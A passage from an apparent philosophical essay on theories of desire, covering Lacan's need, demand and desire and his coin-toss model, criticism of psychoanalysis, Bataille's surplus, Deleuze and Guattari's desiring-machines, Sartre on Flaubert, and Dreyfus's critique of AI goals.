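Scholars dispute whether Hegel meant any of this. *Desire for Hegel* (2024), for example, argues that Kojève's reading brings Hegel's idea of the subject very close to Nietzsche's. Kojève's argument also depends on the assumption that a self takes on the nature of what it wants, which he gives little reason to believe. His examples of the flag and the medal are more convincing. They show that people want more than survival, but defenders of hardwiring could explain both by an inborn taste for approval. If approval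 is a reward, as it was for Juan the dancer, soldiers may want a medal as a lasting sign of it.

The French critic René Girard (1923–2015) argued in *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961) that people copy the desires a model has, or seems to have. Don Quixote longs for a knight's glory because he has read about Amadis of Gaul. Amadis is a character in a book, so the two can never compete. But if the model is a neighbour, both want the same thing, and imitation turns into rivalry. Girard's theory could explain some ruinous feuds, in which the prize matters less than the fact that a rival wants it. His early evidence came mainly from novels, which can't show how common such copying is. Copying isn't confined to humans. The biologist Lee Dugatkin reported in 1992 that female guppies come to prefer a male after seeing him with another female.

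### From need to demand to desire

Lacan accepted that desire depends on other people, but he wanted to explain how this comes about. He started with the helplessness of infants. A baby has biological *needs*, such as food and warmth, that only other people can meet. At first it can only cry, and its parents have to guess why.

Their guesses have lasting effects, as Bruce Fink, an American analyst who has translated Lacan, explains in *The Lacanian Subject* (1995). Suppose a baby cries from some vague discomfort and its mother decides that it is hungry. By feeding it, she gives the cry a meaning it didn't have before. If she answers every cry with food, the baby may come to experience cold and pain as hunger. Later the child has to ask for things in other people's words, whose meanings were settled long before its birth. Lacan uses the term *demand* for a need that someone has put into words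 and addressed to another person.

A three-year-old girl calls her father at bedtime and asks for water. She is a little thirsty, so she has a need. But she is also asking *him*, and if he comes, his coming shows that he loves her. Lacan held that in every demand, a person asks for love as well as for a particular thing.

The father brings the water and she drinks it. Her thirst has gone, but she soon calls again because the water was too warm, and then because she wanted the blue cup. He decides that she really wants company and sits down beside her. He looks at his phone, however, and this does not satisfy her either. No cup of water or visit can prove once and for all that he loves her. In a 1958 lecture, *The Signification of the Phallus*, Lacan defined *desire* as what remains when the appetite for satisfaction is subtracted from the demand for love. In simplified form:

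desire = demand − need

The formula is figurative, since neither term has units. It means that meeting the need leaves something in the demand unanswered. Lacan also places desire in a "margin" where demand tears away from need, an image quoted in Kingston University's *Desire* entry. The remainder is a form of excess that comes from having to ask rather than from an unusually strong appetite.

The last step of the derivation is weak. It shows that water cannot answer a request for love, but not that nothing can, and most children do eventually fall asleep. Lacan's followers can reply that the reassurance wears off and the girl will call again tomorrow, because love is not something her father owns and could hand over. But thirst also returns every day, even though water satisfies it. A reward theorist can also explain the second call without mentioning a lack. The girl may have come to want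 her father for his own sake, as Schroeder's baby comes to want its mother, and his phone may make him less rewarding.

### What does the Other want from me?

Lacan wrote that "man's desire is the Other's desire". The Other is language together with the people who speak it, from whom a child learns what can be wanted. The phrase means partly, as in Kojève, that people want others to want them. It also means that people acquire particular wishes from others, often without noticing.

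Fink gives the example of a patient who means to say "job" and says "schnob". The slip combines "job" with "snob", and perhaps also with "schmuck". A traditional Freudian would take it to reveal that the patient truly resents his father, who preferred an older sibling. But the patient may then remember that his mother was the one who called his father a schmuck and complained that he neglected the boy. The boy stopped himself from loving his father to please her. "I wasn't the one who wanted to reproach him," he may conclude, "she was." The slip expressed an unconscious wish that came from his mother.

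Lacan uses the word *subject* for something that appears in slips like this one, where language fails to represent the speaker. It differs from the patient's personality and from his idea of himself. If asked what he wanted, the patient would probably have said he wanted to be a better person.

The patient's mother never told him to resent his father. He had to guess what would please her, and she may not have known herself. Lacan expressed this uncertainty with an Italian question, "Che vuoi?" ("What do you want?"), in a paper on desire he gave to a meeting of philosophers at Royaumont in September 1960 (No Subject, *The Subversion of the Subject*). He took the question from Jacques Cazotte's novel *The Devil in Love* (1772), in which a devil with a camel's head asks it of the man who has summoned him. Lacan turns the question round, so that the child asks, "What does the Other want *from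 me*?" The patient's answer was that his mother wanted an ally against his father.

Lacan distinguished what a person wants from what causes the wanting. He called the cause *objet petit a*, the object-cause of desire (the *a* stands for *autre*, "other"). The patient wanted to reproach his father. On a Lacanian reading, the cause was a dissatisfaction that he sensed in his mother but could never quite identify. If he had finally told his father off, she would have become dissatisfied with something else, and he would have found a new grievance to share with her. Similarly, the collector with nine thousand stamps wants the missing stamp, but the gap in the album is closer to the cause of his wanting, and once he fills it he notices another.

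Many people explain the missing thing with a fantasy that they once had it and somebody took it away. Kingston University's entry describes the task of analysis as helping patients see that they never had it. LacanOnline's *Our desires are not our own, they are the Other's* (2010) explains that people still have room for their own desires where the Other's wishes are unclear. The patient's mother never said exactly what she wanted, so he had some freedom in how to answer her.

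Lacan treated opacity as part of desire because desire depends on the Other in this way. If a man's wishes depend on what his mother wants, and she doesn't know what she wants, then he can't find out what he wants by looking inward. But this follows only if his wishes do depend on hers, since his uncertainty about his mother is by itself only ignorance about another person.

### The coin-toss model

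Lacan also claimed that the unconscious is structured like a language, with rules that nobody chose. He illustrated this with a model from his 1954–55 seminar, and expanded the model for his written seminar on Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter". In the story, a minister steals a compromising letter from the queen, and the letter's movements determine how each character behaves, although readers never learn its contents.

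The model starts with coin tosses, written as + and −. The signs can also stand for a mother's presence and absence, as in the game with the cotton reel. Lacan groups the tosses in threes, and each triple shares its last two tosses with the next. He codes a triple as 1 if it is constant (+++ or −−−), 2 if it is uneven (++−, −−+, +−− or −++), and 3 if it alternates (+−+ or −+−). His example is the string +++−++−−+−, which Philippe Matherat works through in *Doublures et redoublements* (2007).

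| Tosses | Triple | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +++ | 1 |
| 2–4 | ++− | 2 |
| 3–5 | +−+ | 3 |
| 4–6 | −++ | 2 |
| 5–7 | ++− | 2 |
| 6–8 | +−− | 2 |
| 7–9 | −−+ | 2 |
| 8–10 | −+− | 3 |

The result is 1 2 3 2 2 2 2 3. The coin can fall either way at every toss, but some codes can't follow others. Each triple begins with the last two signs of the one before it. A 1 ends with two signs that are the same and a 3 begins with two different signs, so a 3 can never come directly after a 1. A 1 can never come directly after a 3 either, because a 3 ends with two different signs and a 1 begins with two that are the same.

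The memory for odd and even is easier to see if one compares neighbouring tosses. If S marks two neighbours that are the same and D two that differ, the ten tosses become S S D D S D S D D. Each code now describes two neighbouring letters: 1 is SS, 3 is DD, and 2 is either SD or DS. The current letter is S after a 1 and D after a 3, and each 2 switches it. Another 1 can come only when the current letter is S, and a 3 only when it is D. So the number of 2s between one 1 and the next, or between one 3 and the next, is even, if there are any, and the number between a 1 and a 3 is odd. In Lacan's string, a single 2 separates the 1 from the first 3, and four 2s separate the two 3s.

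Someone who started reading in the middle of a long run of 2s couldn't tell whether a 1 or a 3 might end it without counting back to where the run began. In this sense the chain "remembers" how many 2s have gone by, though no toss affected any other.

Later codes can also settle what earlier ones stood for. Brahnam points out that the codes 2 2 could come from four different sequences of tosses: ++−−, −−++, −++− or +−−+. If the next code is a 1, only the first two remain possible. Freud similarly thought that a later event could give an earlier one a meaning it did not have at the time.

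Lacan then applied a second code. He took the numbers in overlapping groups of three and gave each group a Greek letter according to whether its first and last numbers were symmetrical (1 or 3) or uneven (2). For example, α means that both are symmetrical. The four letters are equally likely, and any of them can come directly after any other. But each letter leaves only two possibilities for the letter two places later. If the first and fourth letters are fixed, only 4 of the 16 pairs of letters can come between them. Lacan compared this to a person's life, in which the past and an expected future together exclude much of what might have happened in between.

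### Law from chance, or a small program

Lacan took the model to show that laws and exclusions can arise from chance once someone records events in symbols. *Why/How Does Anything Have an Unconcious?* [sic] gives a similar reading, in which a random sequence acquires a hidden grammar that appears in conscious speech as errors. On this view, the rules by which language sorts a mother's comings and goings come from the code, not from her movements or her child's choice.

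The word "chance" is misleading here because the coin contributes nothing to the laws, which follow entirely from how Lacan chose to code the tosses. If he had cut them into separate groups of three, any code could follow any other. Matherat notes that putting two kinds of uneven triple under the same number also helps to create the structure. If Lacan had numbered SD and DS differently, readers could always tell from the latest code what might come next, without counting. Fink accepts that the laws depend on the method of coding and that a simpler method would produce none. He thinks Lacan's method imitates how dreams and natural languages work, but the coin tosses can't show whether it does.

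The other reading is that a small program can do what the unconscious does. Matherat draws the model as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. The automaton needs to store only one bit, whether the current letter is S or D, and a few lines of code could print valid sequences forever.

Lydia Liu argues in *The Cybernetic Unconscious* (2010) that Lacan got the model from this kind of source. Lacan's friend Georges Guilbaud, a mathematician, brought game theory and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) to French readers. Guilbaud discussed Poe's story in a 1949 review of a book on game theory, and set out the same eight triples in binary form in a 1954 book, published a few months before Lacan's sessions on Poe. Lacan encouraged the comparison with machines. He told his seminar that a machine with the right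 program could discover a new prime number, and that the number circulating in it would have nothing to do with thought.

If the second reading is right, Lacan is closer to the defenders of hardwiring than his followers usually suggest. He rejects the claim that genes fix what people want, but he treats the process that governs their wishes as something like a computation. The program reproduces only the memory and the exclusions. It can't produce a sequence in which 3 follows 1, but it doesn't miss that sequence as a child misses its mother. The program therefore leaves out the lack it was supposed to explain. The same problem arises when the Lacanian philosophers Slavoj Žižek and Alenka Zupančič write about AI.

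Lacan thought his model also explained why unconscious memories last. On Fink's account, he believed that traces in the brain must fade, so only a chain of symbols could preserve a memory indefinitely. But the chain has to be stored somewhere too, because the count of 2s is lost if nobody writes down the codes and no brain or machine holds them.

The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont accused Lacan of misusing mathematics in *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998). Liu replies that they ignored the game theory and cybernetics behind his exercises. The mathematics of the coin model is sound, and Matherat filled in the steps that Lacan left out. But Lacan did not establish that people's unconscious wishes follow rules of this kind.

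### Testing psychoanalysis

The best-known objection to psychoanalysis is that nothing could prove it wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had redirected his impulses towards something noble. If the theory can explain whatever people do, their behaviour cannot count as evidence for it. Popper still thought much of what Freud wrote was important and might one day become part of a testable science.

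Fink's patient shows how the problem arises in treatment. His analyst can count it as confirmation if he agrees that he took over his mother's grudge, and as resistance if he denies it. Freud quoted this objection in *Constructions in Analysis* (1937) as "heads I win, tails you lose". He replied that analysts shouldn't take either a yes or a no at face value, but should wait to see whether the patient produces new memories that fit the interpretation. This would test the interpretation if analysts said beforehand which memories wouldn't fit, but they rarely do.

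The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Popper's claim that Freud's theories could not be falsified. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he pointed out that Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire. If Freud was right, paranoia should become rarer where society accepts homosexuality, because fewer people will repress it. That prediction could turn out to be false. Freud also published a paper about a patient who seemed to contradict his theory of paranoia, though he went on to argue that she did not.

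Grünbaum objected that the evidence for Freud's theory is bad. Freud had argued that patients recover only if an interpretation matches something real in them, and that successful treatments therefore support the theory. Grünbaum answered that some patients get better without treatment, and others through therapies that use no such interpretations. Patients may also come to remember what their analyst expects. He concluded that clinical reports cannot establish what caused a wish, and that psychoanalysts need evidence from outside the consulting room.

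In 1979, the psychologists Michael Motley and Bernard Baars reported an experiment in which men read out pairs of words designed to make them swap the first sounds. Men who expected an electric shock made more slips related to shocks, while men whose experimenter was a provocatively dressed woman made more sexual ones. This supports Freud's idea that slips can reveal what is on a speaker's mind, but it does not show that they express buried wishes from childhood, much less the wishes of the speaker's mother. The similarity in sound between "job" and "snob" might also be enough to explain "schnob".

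The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended psychoanalysis differently, arguing that it helps people understand themselves and that Freud was wrong to present it as a natural science. Grünbaum objected that an interpretation can be satisfying and still be false about what caused a symptom. Habermas's defence would not suit Lacan, who thought that the unconscious consists of connections between words that have little to do with meaning. In one of Freud's cases, a man's obsession with rats (*Ratten*) came to include the instalments of a debt (*Raten*) simply because the words sound similar. A claim that one word led to another is a causal claim, so it needs evidence like any other.

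*Can Psychoanalysis Speak About?* also questions whether Lacan's work can be a theory at all. Lacan held that words get their significance from other words, not from referring to things. He also treated the belief that people can know an independent reality as a product of desire. But a theory of desire has to be *about* desire, not just another expression of it. Lacan therefore seems to need the ordinary distinction between words and things that he rejects.

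Lacan's claim that desire depends on language should be easier to test, since animals don't speak. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire mother gave milk, the monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. They evidently wanted something besides food, though they had no language in which to ask for it. Lacanians can say that contact is another need, and that desire proper begins with speech. But if they classify everything a speechless creature wants as need, no observation of such creatures could count against the theory. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari criticized Lacan on different grounds, denying that desire starts from a lack at all.

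## Desire as surplus: Bataille, Deleuze and Guattari

Lacan's account of desire starts from a lack, while two other French accounts start from a surplus. Georges Bataille (1897–1962), a librarian, novelist and essayist who had attended Kojève's lectures alongside Lacan, thought that living things take in more energy than they can use and have to get rid of the rest. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari thought that desire makes things, and that people feel a lack largely because their societies arrange for them to feel one.

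### More energy than life can use

Bataille set out his theory in *The Accursed Share* (1988), first published in French in 1949. One of his examples is a calf whose food gives it more energy than it needs to stay alive. It burns part of the surplus by running about and uses the rest to grow, so a farmer who keeps it still gets a fatter calf. Once its growth slows, most of the surplus goes into a bull's restlessness or a cow's pregnancy and milk. If the farmer castrates the male, it grows for a while longer and he can put it to work.

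Reproduction only postpones the problem, because it replaces the growth of one animal with the growth of a herd, which eventually runs out of room. Duckweed, for example, spreads until it covers its pond and then stops. The sun keeps supplying energy to the Earth without receiving any in return, but the space for living things is limited. Bataille concluded that a system that can't grow any further must lose its surplus, "willingly or not, gloriously or catastrophically".

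Bataille thought that life as a whole always has more energy than it needs, even though a particular animal or person may run short. Economists, by contrast, usually start from scarcity. He called the study of this whole flow of energy *general economy*. From this point of view, a tiger is a luxury. A field produces far more calories when planted with potatoes than when used as pasture, so eating animals is a less efficient use of sunlight than eating plants, and eating animals that eat other animals is less efficient still. Bataille thought human beings were the most extravagant of all. He even attributed the scale of the two world wars to industrial surpluses that people had found no better way to use.

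### Sacrifice, potlatch and eroticism

Bataille looked for societies that cared more about spending wealth than about producing it. His source on the Aztecs was Bernardino de Sahagún, a sixteenth-century Spanish friar who wrote down what old Aztecs told him. Each year, the priests chose a handsome prisoner of war to represent the god Tezcatlipoca. He lived like a lord for a year, and people bowed to him in the street. For the last twenty days he had four wives. Then he climbed the temple steps. On each step he broke a flute he had played during the year, and at the top the priests cut out his heart.

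According to Bataille, work turns people into things because it makes them count only for their use. The Aztecs could have kept a prisoner as a useful slave, but by killing him they took him out of the world of use for good. Bataille called the victim "the accursed share", a surplus that people take from their useful wealth in order to destroy it. However, he reports that the Aztecs believed the sun would stop shining without these deaths. If they did, the killings were useful from their point of view.

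*Potlatch* is a ceremonial exchange of gifts among peoples of the northwest coast of North America, such as the Tlingit and the Haida. The best-known study of it is Marcel Mauss's *The Gift*, which records that the word can also mean "to feed" or "to consume". A chief gives a rival lavish presents to humiliate him, and the rival must later give something more lavish in return. Sometimes the challenger destroys his own property instead. Chiefs broke up canoes and threw precious copper bars into the sea, and some Tlingit chiefs killed slaves in front of their rivals.

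In a chapter reprinted in *The Bataille Reader*, Bataille explains that the giver gains rank through this apparent loss, and he calls acquisition the "ultimate purpose" of potlatch. A chief who smashed his copper with no one watching would gain nothing. Bataille thought that people have to waste their surplus but can't stop wanting to acquire things, so they use the waste to acquire prestige.

Bataille expected eroticism to be a clearer case because, he argued, it serves no purpose, whereas sex at least produces children. He thought the horror people feel at sex is part of what makes it attractive. In *Erotism* (1957) he added that each person is a separate, "discontinuous" being, and that lovers are drawn to moments when this separateness seems to give way. But he admitted that if people need something that serves no purpose, it is "useful to have useless values", which he saw as a difficulty.

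### From energy to desire

Sørensen (2012), in *On a universal scale*, explains how Bataille tried to connect the flow of energy through living things with desire. Bataille thought people experience this flow from the inside, as desire. They need to eat, work and save, but they desire *sovereignty*, which means living in the present without serving any further purpose. A man who spends a month's wages on one party gets a little of it. Bataille thought no reform or invention could reconcile need with desire, because satisfying the desire completely would use up everything a person has, including their life.

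The connection between surplus energy and desire is weak. Bataille's argument works only if surplus energy makes people want to squander it, but a body can lose energy without wanting anything. He notes that when living things have no more room to multiply, the energy can escape as heat. Someone who lies in bed all day also gives off nearly all the energy in their food as heat. Physics therefore guarantees that people will lose energy, but it doesn't explain why they would want to squander it, much less why they would do so by breaking canoes.

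Bataille also moves too quickly from life as a whole to individual people. Desires belong to particular people, and a hungry woman may have no energy to spare even if the living world does. Sørensen similarly objects that Bataille does not keep nature and society distinct, and treats money, goods and biological energy as one kind of surplus. Gold can be stored for centuries, while an animal's surplus energy may have to be released in some way.

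These objections don't refute the examples. People in very different societies have admired extravagant loss, and that needs an explanation even if sunlight doesn't provide one.

### Can waste be useful?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some animals' displays work *because* they are wasteful. A peacock's tail is a burden, so only a healthy male can carry a large one, and a peahen who chooses him gets a healthy mate.

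The same reasoning applies to potlatch. Suppose that high rank is worth 10 units to any chief. A rich chief who breaks twenty canoes loses 6, because he has plenty more, but a poor chief loses 15, because his people will go hungry. The rich chief gains 4 overall, while the poor chief would lose 5. Only rich chiefs will therefore break their canoes, and anyone who sees the wreckage can tell that the owner is rich. If losing canoes did no harm, poor chiefs would break them too, and observers could no longer tell who was rich. The display works only if the waste is real and, as Bataille noticed, someone sees it. Natural selection could favour a taste for extravagance in this way.

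Bataille might reply that animals squander far more energy on sex than the growth of their species requires. But a biologist would expect this excess, because natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants than their rivals, not whatever is good for the species. Males competing for the same females may therefore spend much more energy than the species needs.

A better reply for Bataille is that the function of a desire may differ from what the person wants. Sex has the biological function of reproduction, but a couple using contraception want sex, not a baby. Schroeder's critic made the same point about the hungry child, who wants a bread roll, not steady blood sugar. Bataille can therefore accept that display explains how people came to enjoy extravagance and still hold that they want it for its own sake. This reply defends his description of what people want, but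 it doesn't show that the want has no inborn basis.

### Desiring-machines

Deleuze and Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, four years after the student revolt and general strike of May 1968, and directed much of it against psychoanalysis. They held that desire produces real things. They complained that philosophers since Plato had treated desire as a way of acquiring things, which implies that people desire only what they lack. Kant had accepted that desire can produce its object, but his examples were hallucinations and superstitions, in which the object exists only in the mind.

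Deleuze and Guattari's opening page describes a baby at the breast. The breast is a machine that produces a flow of milk, and the mouth is a machine coupled to it that interrupts the flow. The mouth can also connect to other things, such as a thumb in Freud's example of the thumb-sucking baby. They call such couplings *desiring-machines*, and insist that they are "real ones, not figurative ones". On this account, the baby's desire is the working connection between mouth and milk, not a feeling that the breast is missing.

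Deleuze and Guattari's desiring-machines have no purpose, unlike most machines people build, so the word "machine" doesn't make them defenders of hardwiring. To illustrate, they quote the writer Henri Michaux on what they call a schizophrenic table. Its maker had no plan and kept adding to it, each addition giving him something more to add to, until nothing else would fit. The framework gradually took over the top, so nobody could use it as a table, and it was almost too heavy to move.

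Deleuze and Guattari compare this way of working to *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for the work of a handyman who makes do with whatever is lying around. An engineer gets parts to suit a plan, while the handyman uses scraps from earlier jobs, which limit his options without determining what he makes. Similarly, desire has material causes and depends on what happens to be available, but it follows no fixed programme.

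Deleuze and Guattari also claim that desiring-machines "work only when they break down". One way to understand this is that when a baby sucks its thumb, its mouth has stopped doing its job of feeding, and that failure gives the baby something new to want. They think a body can even find its own organization unbearable. They call the state of having no organization the *body without organs*, and identify the pull towards it with Freud's death drive.

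Deleuze and Guattari reject the claim that genes or a designer fix what a creature wants, but accept that desire is a material process. They think this process extends beyond the brain, since a baby's desiring-machine includes its mother's breast. According to No Subject's entry on *Anti-Oedipus*, they also deny that there is a desiring subject and hold that there are only flows of desire that pass through people. If they are right, looking inward is a poor way to discover a desire, because much of it lies outside the person.

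### Who makes the gap in the album?

If desire is productive, why do people so often feel that something is missing? Deleuze and Guattari answer that society creates and organizes the lack. A Lacanian would point to the gap in the album of the collector with nine thousand stamps. But a publisher created that gap by printing a space for every stamp, and a post office may have printed few copies of the missing one so that collectors would compete for it. If the collector had stuck his stamps in a scrapbook, he might have enjoyed adding to it for years without missing any.

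This explains some lacks well, but it doesn't fit Deleuze and Guattari's own example. A hungry baby doesn't need society to teach it to cry when there is no breast. Lacan's followers can also reply that publishers can sell albums with gaps only to people who already tend to feel incomplete.

Deleuze and Guattari had a political reason for rejecting the idea that people simply want what they lack. Spinoza had asked why people fight for their own servitude as if it were their salvation, and the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich had asked why ordinary people supported fascism. Deleuze and Guattari answered that, under certain conditions, people wanted fascism and were not merely mistaken about their interests. Lies and fear may explain much of that support, but a theory of desire should allow for people who knew what they were supporting and liked it.

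The theory's main weakness is its breadth. A waterwheel interrupts a stream much as a mouth interrupts a flow of milk, yet a waterwheel doesn't want anything. Deleuze and Guattari find machines everywhere in nature and industry, and some later writers have seen actual machines as bearers of excess, but the theory needs a way to tell which couplings are desires. Michel Foucault suggested in his preface to *Anti-Oedipus* that the book is best read as an art. That may be the kindest reading, but it leaves little evidence for the claim that desire produces reality.

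### Excess over what?

Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), a French philosopher born in Lithuania, argued in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) that the desire for another person deepens as one gets closer, because the other person always remains separate and can never become one's own. Hunger, by contrast, goes away when someone eats. *A Commentary on "Philosophy and the Idea of the Infinite"* gives the struggle for justice as an example. A woman who starts helping a homeless man may notice how much more he needs, and how many others need help too. She need not be making up for something missing in her own life, since Levinas thought that even a person who lacks nothing can have this desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, he held that another person's call interrupts people's selfish drives. A gambler's craving may also get stronger with every bet, but he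 wants his own excitement, while she wants to help the man.

Levinas thus measures excess against self-interest. Bataille measures it sometimes against the energy a body needs to stay alive, and sometimes against what the growth of a species requires. Energy Philosophy's *Abundance surplus intimacy* quotes him as saying that a society always produces more than it needs to survive. Elsewhere he refers to a society's "real needs", those it would suffer from not meeting. But he also thought that sacrifice helped hold a community together. If he was right, the Aztecs might have suffered without it, which would make it a real need by his own definition.

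Whether a desire is excessive depends on the standard used. A chief's desire to break his canoes plainly exceeds what his body needs, but so does a taste for music, and defenders of hardwiring have never said that people want only food and warmth. The desire may not exceed what helps him survive and have children. If breaking the canoes wins him allies and wives, he may leave more descendants than a chief who keeps his. Whether the desire exceeds his own good depends partly on what he cares about, since a man who values honour above comfort might think the canoes worth losing. Deleuze and Guattari can't easily call the desire excessive by any of these standards, because they deny that desire has a function it could exceed.

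Defenders of hardwiring can fairly easily explain why people want what is bad for them, because natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, even if they reduce happiness. A gene that makes men crave rank can spread even if it makes most of them miserable, provided that its carriers leave more children on average. A man who ruins himself over a feud may therefore be acting on a desire that selection favoured. Defenders of hardwiring would find it harder to explain an apparently inborn desire that had reliably left people with fewer descendants for many generations and was still common. Bataille's examples don't establish that any desire fits this description.

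## Desires found or made in living: Sartre, Dreyfus, Paul and Callard

A craving for rank might explain why Bataille's chiefs broke their canoes, but many ambitious people do something else, such as write novels. Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980), the French existentialist, thought that explanations by general drives always leave out why a desire took the form it did. Three American philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus, L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, later argued that people acquire some of their most important desires as they live and could not have specified them beforehand. All four rely on familiar cases, such as falling in love or having a child, and don't need Freud's unconscious or Bataille's surplus energy.

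### Why Flaubert wrote

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre examines how the critic Paul Bourget explained the novelist Gustave Flaubert. According to Bourget, grand ambitions and a feeling of invincible power kept the young Flaubert in constant exaltation. He escaped his need for violent action and intense feeling by turning to literature, as precocious boys tend to do at about eighteen.

Sartre thought every step of this story left something out. Ambition might have made Flaubert patient or gloomy instead of exalted. A young man who craves intense feeling can look for fights or love affairs. If he prefers a symbolic outlet, he can paint or compose, and Flaubert once wrote that he could have been a great actor. Bourget also had the timing wrong, because Flaubert's letters show he felt a tormenting need to write from early childhood.

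The story also starts from an ambition that Bourget doesn't explain. Gustave had literary ambition and his brother Achille didn't, much as one rock has moss on it and the next has none. Appealing to more general tendencies doesn't explain a desire either. Sartre imagines a friend, Pierre, who likes rowing. Someone might say that Pierre likes rowing because he likes outdoor sports, and likes outdoor sports because he likes sport, or play in general. This classifies his taste under broader and broader headings, as early botanists classified plants, but it doesn't explain why he rows.

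Sartre himself thought that every want expresses a person's *original project*, a basic way of relating to the world that the person has freely chosen. The project exists only in the person's wants and is not an earlier event that causes them, so Pierre's rowing and his jealousy would express the same choice in different circumstances. Sartre proposed to identify such projects by comparing many of a person's acts, a method he called existential psychoanalysis. He thought that all projects share one aim, which is to be conscious and yet as complete as a thing that depends on nothing else. He called this the desire to be God. Nobody can fulfil it, and Sartre, like Lacan, defined desire as a lack.

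Sartre opposes hardwiring on all four claims, though least on self-knowledge. He denied that inherited dispositions come before a person's choice, so genes can't be the origin of desire. He also denied that a desire could be a state of the nerves, because he thought an ambition is about something and a nerve is only a piece of matter. Prediction fails because people can revoke their choice at any moment. Sartre rejected the unconscious and held that people are always conscious of their project, but that they lack the concepts to pick it out, much as native speakers use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules. He called this a "mystery in broad daylight". People who want to know their own project have to study their behaviour as if it were someone else's.

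Sartre was right about the gaps in Bourget's story, but they don't show that Flaubert's ambition had no causes. He admitted that a thousand circumstances might have turned Flaubert towards writing, but dismissed this suggestion because nobody could discover them. They may still have operated. General laws can also explain a particular outcome when combined with a particular history, as with the boy whose father praised him for finding stamps. Flaubert may have won praise for his stories while his brother Achille won it for something else.

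Sartre also cannot explain why Gustave chose one project and Achille another; he can say only that the choices were free. Unless one already believes in such choices, this leaves the difference between the brothers as unexplained as Bourget left it. Sartre later gave circumstances more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre*, he combined existential psychoanalysis with a Marxist account of class. He also returned to Flaubert in the multivolume *The Family Idiot* (1971–2).

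### Needs that become definite when someone meets them

Dreyfus (1929–2017) arrived at his view of desire by criticizing artificial intelligence. In the early 1970s, most researchers in the field wrote programs that stored facts and followed explicit rules. A programmer could give such a program a purpose by adding a list of objectives, with a number for the importance of each. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human needs don't work like this. His argument has three premises:

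1. When people feel a need, they often don't know what would satisfy it. They feel restless and have to search.
2. Finding something that satisfies the need makes the need itself more specific.
3. A program can pursue a goal only if someone has stated the goal beforehand.

It follows that programs don't have the kind of needs people have. Dreyfus also concluded that people "do not begin with a genetic table of needs or values".

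Dreyfus took the second premise from the philosopher Samuel Todes, who called the first satisfaction of a need a *creative discovery*. Dreyfus's main example is a man who falls in love. Before he met this woman, he didn't need her in particular. Now nobody else will do, and he feels he had lacked her all along. Dreyfus thinks this feeling is misleading, because the man's need became a need for *her* only when he found her.

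The man's earlier state was more than ignorance, because no one could have told him which woman he needed. He might have been just as happy with someone else if he had met her first. A sailor with scurvy, by contrast, needs vitamin C whether or not he knows it, and a doctor could tell him so.

This argument counts against the idea that the particular things people want are inborn. It allows for vaguer inborn needs, since Dreyfus said that a general need was there from the start. He also thought that people can't predict such changes from their earlier concerns, so they lack self-knowledge at least about wants that haven't yet become definite. But he accepted that human experience, including desire, results from physical processes in the body, and objected only to describing those processes as sorting through stored facts and goals.

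### Goals that nobody wrote down

The third premise described most programs in 1972 reasonably well, but it doesn't fit programs that learn. The learner with the light and the juice is a simple exception, because it got rewards only for juice but came to value the light too.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, described one such learning system, a backgammon program that had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It learned the values of positions from the results of those games, without anyone specifying which positions were worth reaching, and it played as well as a good human tournament player.

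Dreyfus replied that a programmer still has to write the rule that determines the reward. In backgammon this is easy, because the rules of the game determine who has won. No such rule determines how well a person's life is going, and people don't need one, because their needs and emotions give them a direct sense of it. But a brain could compute a reward without the person consulting any rule, just as a thirsty man enjoys water without knowing how his brain registers it.

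Engineers have also found ways to avoid writing the rule. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to define one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons.

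The third premise is therefore false if it means someone must spell out each goal. A weaker version is true, since somebody had to build the robot's learning process, and a person's judgments supplied its standard. But natural selection produced the human learning process, and parents and teachers supply many of its standards, so the weaker version doesn't distinguish people from programs.

One of Dreyfus's own examples also counts against the premise. In a story that may be apocryphal, the US army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well until researchers tried it on new photographs. The army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus told the story to show that networks lack common sense. But if the story is true, it also shows that chance differences in the weather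 determined what the network learned to detect, and that its makers didn't realize this until it failed on the new photographs.

Dreyfus granted in 1992 that engineers might in principle copy the brain's mechanisms, but thought substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. He was wrong about the progress, since neural networks trained partly by reward now write software and prove theorems. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert had already accused him of a similar mistake, concluding that no algorithm could work when he could not imagine how one would. Dreyfus could still insist that real needs require a vulnerable body brought up in a culture. That might rule out desire in machines, but it wouldn't show that human desires lack a mechanism.

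### A decision with missing numbers

The man in Dreyfus's example had a vague need, and love made it specific. Some experiences may change people more, by replacing what they care about. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child is often such an experience. Paul thinks nobody can rationally choose whether to have a first child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, though people commonly decide this way.

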